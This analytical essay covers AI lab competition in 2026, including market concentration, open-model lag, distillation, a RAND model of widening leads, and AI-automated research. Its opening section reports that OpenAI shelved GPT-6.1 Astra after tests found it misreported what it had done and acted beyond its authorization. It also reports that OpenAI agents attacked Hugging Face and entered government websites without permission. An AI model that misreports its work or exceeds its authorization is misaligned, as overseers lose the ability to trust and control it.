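OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was late. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it expanded its safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

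OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described expectations of a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model. Tests had found more deception than in GPT-6 Astra, including cases where the model did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorization, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

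The launch failed when measured against the stated plan, but customers never judged the product. Libra is the closest of the older cases, but here OpenAI's own staff refused consent. They were also under outside pressure. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

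Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5 percent of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), though Fable's score left out nine tasks. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, noted that the two models had the same price per token, 20 percent below their predecessors', so most of the difference in cost must come from the number of tokens each used. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that some early testers complained that the new model got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing.

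Fifty days is a short delay for a phone or a processor, but it is nearly two months, the longest lead the AI Futures Project saw among the top American labs in February 2026. One lab's safety decision can therefore change which lab is ahead, though the change may not last.

### Leaders dethroned every few months

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described an industry whose leader changed every few months. OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook its own. By spring, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses. Then OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and narrowed the gap in coding tools. The companies' own forecasts were wrong in both directions. Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 revenue target, a rate of 30 billion dollars a year, eight months early, while OpenAI missed internal targets for revenue and users.

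Events since then support part of this account. Axios warned that the hottest company of the spring could be overtaken by summer, but in August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) still called OpenAI and Anthropic the two leading labs. In November they were close rivals again. Axios was also treating several contests as one. The lead in model quality changed often and the lead in business revenue changed once, while OpenAI had the most users throughout. The leader in every contest was OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Someone who bet in 2025 on those three together would have done well, but a bet on any one of them to have the best model would have looked wrong for part of the year.

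Treating a single setback as a sign of decline was just as risky. On 3 September, Constellation Research wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI was trying to "get its groove back" and was releasing models more slowly than its rivals. That was a fair description of the summer, but OpenAI released at least seven models in the eleven weeks that began that day, even though it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partway through.

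Suppose that 20 of 100 hypothetical AI labs are in decline, and that in any year 60 percent of declining labs and 30 percent of healthy ones have a bad launch. Then 12 declining labs and 24 healthy ones have a bad launch. A bad launch therefore raises the chance that a lab is in decline from 20 to 33 percent, but a forecaster who concludes from it that the lab is in decline will be wrong two times in three.

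Refusal by outside developers can be a stronger sign that a platform will fail. If 20 of 100 platforms will fail, and developers stay away from 60 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest, they stay away from 12 that will fail and 8 that won't. A platform that developers avoid then has a 60 percent chance of failing. This forecast applies only to the platform, however, and ChatGPT kept growing while OpenAI's app platforms came and went.

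Bad launches look less serious than they are because the well-known recoveries come from companies that could afford another attempt. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 for its chatbot, Pi, and within nine months Microsoft had hired most of its staff. Good launches can mislead forecasters too. In mid-2025, Thompson judged that ChatGPT had won the consumer market and was more likely to extend its dominance than lose it. ChatGPT still had the most users in spring 2026, but Google had been taking market share from it since autumn 2025.

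## Do the same forces act on the AI labs?

Unlike Google+, a chatbot can be useful to someone whose friends don't use it. Customers could still find it hard to leave a lab, for example if they rely on apps that run only on its models or on agents adapted to their systems.

### Apps that can call any model

Evans argues that AI models have no equivalent of the loop between users and programs that kept Windows dominant. An app maker reaches a lab's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The app's customers usually don't know or care which model it uses, so a lab that gains users doesn't give app makers a new reason to choose it. An app maker can also switch to another model by changing the connection and testing the results.

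Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with competitive frontier models, which overtake each other every few weeks. He knows of no mechanism that would give one of them a lead the others could never match. He doubts that ChatGPT's huge audience is such a mechanism, because most people use it lightly. In 2025, 80 percent of its users sent fewer than 1,000 messages, or under three a day on average, and only about 5 percent paid.

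Evans allows for two ways this could change. If models could keep learning from the people who use them, the most popular model would improve fastest, which would be a network effect. Costs could also rise until only a few companies could afford to compete. This happened without network effects in airliners, where Boeing and Airbus are left, and in the most advanced chips, where the Taiwanese company TSMC is nearly alone. His argument is therefore evidence against leader persistence, but it leaves open whether the market will concentrate.

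### Customers with two suppliers

Many businesses already pay more than one lab. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, analysed payments by American businesses that use Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for AI of any kind. If no business had paid both labs, the first two figures would add up to 85.4 percent, far more than the share that paid for AI at all. The share paying both must be at least

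44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent

which is about half of the businesses that pay for AI. Such multi-homing leaves room for newcomers. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, went from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of businesses in a single month.

An organisation that uses two suppliers may still rely mainly on one. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on an August survey of 169 organisations with at least 100 employees. It covered platforms for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of these organisations, 75 used OpenAI's platform, 65 used Google's, 45 used Anthropic's and 31 used Microsoft's. That is an average of about 1.3 platforms per organisation, so some must use more than one. But 69 percent of the organisations using OpenAI's platform called it their main one, compared with 38 percent for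 Anthropic's.

The main platform for running agents is harder to replace than a chatbot because it controls which files and tools each agent may use and what happens when a step fails. Buyers seem aware of the risk. When asked about letting a model provider run this platform, 28 percent of survey respondents named inflexibility across models and tools as their main concern, and another 16 percent named lock-in. The survey is weak evidence about which provider is winning. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, but the sample also changed each time.

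### Memory, agents and the cost of leaving

ChatGPT and its rivals can remember earlier conversations, which makes them more useful to regular users. Evans calls this "stickiness" rather than a network effect, because one person's saved history doesn't make the product more useful to anyone else.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists larger switching costs for businesses. A company may have connected a lab's coding agent to its own software, set up passwords and permissions, and written instructions and tests for one model. Suppose redoing this work costs 30,000 dollars and a rival's model is 30 percent cheaper. A business that spends 5,000 dollars a month on AI would save 1,500 a month and need 20 months to recover the cost, by which time both models will be obsolete. A business that spends 500,000 a month would save 150,000 a month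 and recover the cost in about six days, or in two months if switching cost it ten times as much.

Switching costs therefore protect a lab less with the customers that provide most of its revenue. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

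Taboga's main evidence that switching costs matter comes from mid-2025. Closed models, whose parameters the lab keeps private, then handled about 80 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many labs' models. They cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models that performed about 90 percent as well. Taboga concludes that customers were paying for reliability and to avoid the trouble of switching. But by July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs had only 23 percent of the traffic. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is too large for that to explain, so whatever held customers in 2025 had weakened within a year.

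### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models can limit a leading lab's power even if none of them ever takes first place. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to train a model and earns $200 million a month from it until a free equivalent appears. The lab loses $200 million if that takes four months and gains $200 million if it takes six. The lag is therefore worth measuring carefully, but estimates of it differ a great deal.

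In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of three months since the start of 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since the start of that year, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. The lag is the time since a closed model first beat the open model's score. For example, if closed models scored 150 on 1 January, 154 on 1 March and 158 on 1 May, and the best open model on 1 June scores 153, the lag runs from 1 March and is three months. But the scores are uncertain. If the open model could really be as good as the March model, the lag runs from 1 May and is only one month.

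Epoch AI uses a generous standard for whether an open model has drawn level. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results and counts the open model as level if it wins in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. And leading labs don't always release their best models, which keeps those models out of the comparison.

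The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the first of these concerns on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. The model was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on the tests CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them private (CAISI, 2026). It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent on a mathematics competition, but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a private software test.

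*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the gap with one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era. An old test can hide a gap because the best models have nearly perfect scores on it.

The lag also varies with the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry reached a similar figure in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

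| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability since 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

The three Epoch AI figures (3, 4, then 6 to 7 months) aren't comparable, so they don't show that the gap doubled in a year. The first is an average over almost three years, the second covers five months, and the third concerns a single skill. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in that skill during most of 2025, so AISI's own estimates shrank.

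Open models also seem to be gaining on closed ones in the length of task they can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they lag by about 4.4 months on this measure, which means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Both rates come from a short history, though, so they may well not continue.

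The newest general estimate is close to the earlier ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. All of these estimates are well below the one-year lag that Epoch AI had estimated when Aschenbrenner predicted that the lag would grow.

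### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is one possible reason the lag has stayed short. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, many of them involving agents and coding, which were later among Kimi K3's strongest areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data, and no court has ruled on the claims.

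Copying answers has limits, however. A model that imitates another sees only the situations the stronger model got into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it reaches a situation it never saw in training and may not know how to recover. Taboga gives the chance of at least one such departure in a task of T steps, if each step carries a chance ε, as

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If an imitator has a 1 percent chance of departing from the stronger model's path at each step, it departs in about 10 percent of 10-step tasks but in 63 percent of 100-step tasks. Labs can also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

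AISI's results fit this account. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, was about four months behind on short hacking exercises and nearly seven months behind on a 32-step simulated attack. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep going. If distillation helps more on short tests than on long work, public test scores will overstate how good open models are at the work businesses pay most for.

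### Governments

Facebook needed regulators' consent to issue Libra, whereas governments have mostly let AI labs release models first and scrutinized them afterward. They affect the labs through their supplies and customers instead. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. These controls did not stop DeepSeek from training a strong model, and some analysts say the chip shortage forced its engineers to be efficient. But a shortage of computing power still hurts a lab that has a popular model. Within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing power to meet demand.

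Other measures shield American labs from Chinese rivals. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A US bill to keep federal agencies from using such models had not passed by August 2026. Investigations of the leading firms work in the opposite direction. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has studied whether partnerships between cloud companies and labs limit other firms' access to computing power.

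Senators could drive members out of Libra by threatening a few of the companies backing it. A government cannot withdraw an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. But it can keep the model out of public offices and regulated industries, which would leave those customers with fewer suppliers to choose from.

### Where the money goes

Customers are thus fairly free to move and have cheap alternatives, which should make it hard for a few labs to dominate. Spending nevertheless became more concentrated in 2026. *2026* (2026), the investment firm Menlo Ventures' annual study of business spending on AI, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 percent of the total, up from 50 percent a year earlier. The total grew from 33 to 177 billion dollars a year, so the other suppliers more than tripled their sales while losing share. Part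 of the labs' gain came from selling finished products as well as access to models. Spending on their coding agents grew from 1 to 24 billion dollars.

In the narrower market for access through APIs, Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent, OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31, and Google's fell from 21 to 9. Those three shares alone give an HHI of

2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

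The other suppliers had 12 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026, so they add at most 144 points to the 2025 index and 25 to the 2026 index. The market went from the equivalent of about 3.6 equal-sized firms to about 2.5. Anthropic's growth more than accounts for the increase in the index, since Google's losses lowered it.

Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and, at the top of the same page, congratulates it on its stock-market listing, so it has an interest in a flattering result. The estimates also rest on a small survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the study. But even if 10 of Anthropic's 55 percentage points really belonged to OpenAI and Google in equal parts, the HHI would still be about 3,500, nearly twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

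In 2024 Google had its own chips, huge profits and a model as good as anyone's, yet within a year it lost more than half of its share of this market, while the market became more concentrated. Anthropic's lead is also less settled than it appears from Menlo's figures. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September 2026, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024.

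### Why tokens and dollars disagree

Measured by tokens, the market looks entirely different. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens it handled rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. If open models handle a share t of the tokens and closed models cost r times as much per token, the closed models' share of spending is

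(1 − t) × r / [(1 − t) × r + t]

Open models handle 78 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, so closed models could take three-quarters of the money only if they cost roughly ten times as much per token. In Menlo's survey, open models had 19 percent of usage at an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for closed ones. Closed models therefore cost about 5.4 times as much, which leaves open models with 4 percent of spending, the same figure Menlo reports.

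Token counts also give a lot of weight to cheap work. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, so in October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests that seemed to come from people. Most of those tokens are repeated input, for which labs charge much less. Agents accounted for 79 percent of the tokens in November but only 54 percent of the spending.

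Tokens are better evidence about whether customers can do without the leading labs, because they show how much work people already give to cheaper models. Spending is better evidence about which labs can pay for the next round of training, since a lab with 4 percent of spending will struggle to fund a frontier model from its sales, even if it handles a fifth of the tokens.

The samples differ as well. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models, and more than half of its usage in 2025 came from outside the United States. Large companies often buy through private contracts or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenRouter's data include none of those purchases. Ramp's data leave out free tools, employees' personal accounts and large companies that manage their spending elsewhere. Menlo surveyed only American businesses, so its figures exclude the hundreds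 of millions of people who use ChatGPT at home.

Open-weight models also do less to limit concentration than one might expect from how many there are. In Menlo's survey, 61 percent of American businesses' spending on open models went to Moonshot's Kimi, 15 percent to DeepSeek, 11 percent to Zhipu's GLM, 7 percent to Meta's Llama and 3 percent to Alibaba's Qwen. The HHI of that small market is at least 4,125, slightly higher than for API access as a whole. Although customers can download any of these models for free, they still tend to spend their money on the best one.

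### Models, clouds and chips

Akimitsu found that AI model developers were among the least concentrated parts of the supply chain. This does not contradict Menlo, because Akimitsu measured something different. One of Akimitsu's measures is the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, out of a total of 164. The HHI on this measure is about 490, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. But the measure gives a model with no customers the same weight as one that earns billions.

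| Layer | What it counts | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Frontier models released, 2025 | about 490 |
| Model use | Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Revenue, 2025 | 1,410 |
| Model access for businesses | Spending, 2026 | at least 4,067 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Share of supply, 2025 | 4,174 |
| AI chips | Leading firm's 86 percent share | at least 7,396 |
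| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC's 90 percent share | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the smallest circuits | One supplier, ASML | about 10,000 |

All the figures except the one for model access come from Akimitsu. The chip figure is the square of the 86 percent share Akimitsu reports. The cloud market is surprisingly open, with three companies holding 63 percent of it. The markets for AI chips, their packaging and the machines that print the circuits are far more concentrated than any of the markets for models. Fast memory, which only three companies make, is about as concentrated as business spending on model access.

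Evans and Akimitsu disagree about what that concentration means. Evans points out that TSMC's near-monopoly gives it little power over companies further along the chain, since nobody writes apps for TSMC. Akimitsu worries about what happens if such a supplier stops delivering. Both can be right, because TSMC cannot decide which lab makes the best model, but an interruption at its factories would hurt all of them. The labs' dependence on the same chip suppliers has opposing implications for a forecast. It means that no lab, except perhaps Google, has chips that its rivals couldn't buy at some price, but it also favours the labs that can pay most when chips are scarce.

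Many firms compete in the market for models, but almost all of them are in China or the United States. When Akimitsu groups the developers of frontier models by nationality, the HHI rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese developers released 48 percent of these models and American developers 41 percent.

### Two Chinese releases and the stock market

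Investors have twice had to decide quickly how much a strong Chinese model threatened the leading labs, first when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and again when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end web coding tests. But a government assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

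Taboga compared share prices over the few days in which markets reacted to each release:

| | DeepSeek R1 (%) | Kimi K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1 |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1 |
| Futures on OpenAI | none | −5.0 |
| Futures on Anthropic | none | −1.8 |

The overall market fell equally both times, but different companies took the heaviest losses. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs and charged less than a tenth of what OpenAI did for a comparable model. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and they sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as leading American models, counting the tokens it used, so it gave investors no similar reason to expect lower demand for chips. It did add another nearly top-ranked model to the market, and the shares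 of other Chinese labs selling similar models fell most. One of those labs, Zhipu, had made the highest-scoring open model until then.

Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a service that includes not only the model but also tools, computing capacity, guarantees and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Companies that own those other parts can survive the arrival of an equally good model, as Alibaba and Tencent did with small losses, but labs with little besides their model cannot. On this view, older businesses like those that held back IBM's PC unit are an advantage in AI.

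The evidence for that reading is suggestive at best. Taboga warns that both periods fell in earnings season, and that during the second, semiconductor shares also fell and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Alphabet also fits the reading badly, since it has its own search engine, cloud and chips, yet its shares fell further than the futures on OpenAI.

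Later events are stronger evidence that a cheap rival need not ruin the leaders. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by the four leading American labs' closed models fell from 64 to 23 percent, but the number of tokens those models handled grew almost fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from 44 billion dollars in the spring of 2025 to 82 billion a year later. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which immediately took first place in the ranking where Kimi K3 had come third.

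## When a lead could feed on itself

Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own models in the same way. The older products did not help their makers like this. Windows Phone did not make Microsoft's engineers faster at designing phones, and Google could not use Google+ to write a better social network. If a strong model speeds up its owner's research, a lead in AI could widen by itself, and the failures of IBM, Microsoft and Google would be a poor guide to what happens next.

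The idea has a partial precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But rivals could buy the same computers and design software, whereas an AI lab can keep its best model to itself for a while.

### Feedback against diffusion

Whether a lead widens also depends on how fast it leaks away. In a simplified, invented model, a lab's lead is the number of months its nearest rival would need to reach the same point, working at an ordinary pace without help from AI. Each month the lead grows by a fraction f, because the leader's better models speed up its research, and shrinks by a fraction d, because ideas, staff and copied outputs reach the rival. After one month, a lead of L months becomes

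L × (1 + f − d)

If f is 10 percent and d is 25 percent, a 4-month lead shrinks to 4 × 0.85¹², or about 0.6 months, within a year. If f is 25 percent and d is 10 percent, it grows to 4 × 1.15¹², or about 21 months.

Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends only on whether f is larger than d, and its starting size affects how much it changes. Even a one-month lead, which is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for the top American labs, would grow to about five months in a year under the favourable figures.

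The feedback would help whichever lab was ahead. If a lab with a one-month lead loses fifty days, about as long as OpenAI needed to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, it ends up nearly three weeks behind, and its rival's lead then starts to grow.

### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, presents a much fuller model of two competing economies, a leader and a follower, once AI can do any work a person can. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer close it by its own efforts.

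Sytsma tracks the gap in the quality of the two economies' technology (x), in how widely they deploy AI (z), in their AI hardware (h) and in their income (y). Each is a difference between logarithms, so 0 means that the economies are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. The first three change each year by

x′ = s₁ + g₁x + β × min(z, h)

z′ = s₂ + ρx + g₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

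h′ = s₃ + μy + g₃h

The s terms are head starts that last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. Each g is the rate at which a gap widens on its own, or closes on its own if g is negative. The other terms link the gaps. Companies learn how to improve their AI when it is widely used (β), better AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ). The τ term holds the leader back if it wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

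When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if both

g₁ + g₂ < 0 and g₁ × g₂ > β × ρ

Suppose g₁ and g₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by nearly a fifth a year on its own. For the lead to keep growing, the product of β and ρ must then exceed the product of g₁ and g₂, which is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 percent a year, because each gap widens the other. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel.

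Sytsma always takes g₂ to be negative. If the technology gap feeds on itself, g₁ is positive, so the product g₁ × g₂ is negative and the second condition cannot hold. Self-improving AI is therefore sufficient for a widening lead in this model, but it is not necessary, because the flywheel can widen a lead without it.

Income depends on the technology and deployment gaps and on a gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Capital may adjust to a productivity lead quickly or slowly, and hardware may be plentiful or scarce, which gives four cases:

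| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead widens if use and quality reinforce each other strongly enough (βρ > g₁g₂) | The lead widens if income buys hardware fast enough (βμ > g₁(g₃ + μ)) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same condition, but the income gap opens later | The same kind of loop, with delays from capital |

A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader. If g₁ and g₃ are −0.2, β is 0.5 and μ is 0.05, the left side of the condition for scarce hardware is 0.025 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead fades. If μ is 0.1 instead, the two sides are 0.05 and 0.02, and the lead widens because the leader's income has bought hardware that the follower cannot afford.

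### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. β and ρ ranged from 0 to 1 because no earlier technology gives a guide to them. μ ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of national income a year on AI infrastructure. One unit of AI labour could do the work of 1 to 16 people.

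The most important range is that of g₁, from −0.30 to 0.50. To get the upper limit, Sytsma started from an estimate that better software doubles what AI developers can do with the same computing power every six months, a rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research might make that progress four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4. Sytsma assumed that half of the addition would improve the economy's technology and that a quarter of it would stay with the leader:

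3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53

which Sytsma rounded down to 0.50. The quarter is a simplifying assumption about diffusion. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1.

The lead widened in 79 percent of the runs and faded in 21 percent. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Longer head starts made such gaps more common but barely changed how often the lead faded.

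The 79 percent owes a lot to the choice of ranges. With g₁ spread evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, it is positive in 62.5 percent of draws, and every one of those runs must diverge. Dividing Sytsma's totals on that basis gives approximate counts for each group:

| Result after 20 years | Self-improving technology | No self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lead fades | 0 | about 840 |
| Lead widens, but less than 100-fold | about 560 | about 570 |
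| Leader at least 100 times richer | 1,942 | 82 |
| Total | about 2,500 | about 1,500 |

Without self-improvement, the lead faded in more than half of the runs and became extreme in about one in twenty. Of those 82 extreme cases, 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware and only 2 from the flywheel alone. In runs that diverged without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after two decades, so many of the "decisive" advantages were modest. The finding that self-improvement is not necessary is correct, but most of the dramatic results depend on it.

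Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package of measures against the leader's chips, hardware investment and learning prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5 percent of the extreme cases without self-improvement, but in only 6.2 percent of those with it. Starting the measures earlier generally helped more than making them stronger.

Sytsma describes these results as conditional on the assumptions, not as a forecast. The model assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly, although an appendix shows that a lead can also widen if the replacement is imperfect. It also assumes that nobody loses control of an AI system or misuses one, and that the rates stay constant, so the follower does not try harder as it falls further behind. If the follower did, Sytsma notes, some gaps that would otherwise widen forever would settle at a large but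 finite size.

### From economies to labs

A lab has the same loops on a smaller scale. Its users can help it improve its models, and its revenue pays for chips. But several forces that close gaps are stronger between companies than between rival economies. A lab that falls behind can raise money from investors instead of relying on its own income, rent computing power from the same cloud companies as the leader, and hire the leader's staff. Customers can also use two suppliers at once.

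The technology gap may also change faster. Sytsma's range for g₁ means that the gap, left to itself, shrinks by at most 2.5 percent a month or grows by at most 4.3 percent. At those rates, a 4-month lead would be between 3 and 6.6 months after a year. The invented model for labs used changes of 15 percent a month in either direction.

An economy can also keep its lead while its companies overtake one another. If the United States stayed ahead of China for twenty years while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept passing one another, Sytsma's leader, the United States, would have a lasting advantage, but none of the three labs would.

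### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

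OpenAI instead measures how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs models for customers.

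Both sets of figures are the labs' own estimates, and they cannot be compared directly because a task that Claude leads under supervision might count as a failure at OpenAI if the supervisor had to step in. The figures also do not show how much faster research has become. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work in its research organisation, but warned that progress would probably speed up by less than such numbers suggest. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

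Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If agents make coding ten times faster, a project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, research would move only twice as fast.

Anthropic's own judgement is in that range. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders have trouble checking such estimates. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very hard to run accurately, and that test problems often do not resemble frontier research.

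These speeds put a rough limit on f. A 4-month lead grows by 25 percent in a month only if the leader gains a month of progress on its rival. If the rival had no help from AI, the leader would have to work at twice the ordinary speed, which Anthropic did not think it had reached. Rivals do have help, so the difference in speed is smaller. If the leader worked at 1.9 times the ordinary speed and its rival at 1.5 times, f would be 0.4 ÷ 4, or 10 percent.

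If both labs worked at 1.9 times the ordinary speed, f would be zero, and the rival would need 2.1 months to make up those 4 months of progress. Automation at every lab can therefore shorten the time rivals need to catch up. The labs' figures show that automation is growing quickly at two labs at once, but not that it is growing faster at the leading lab.

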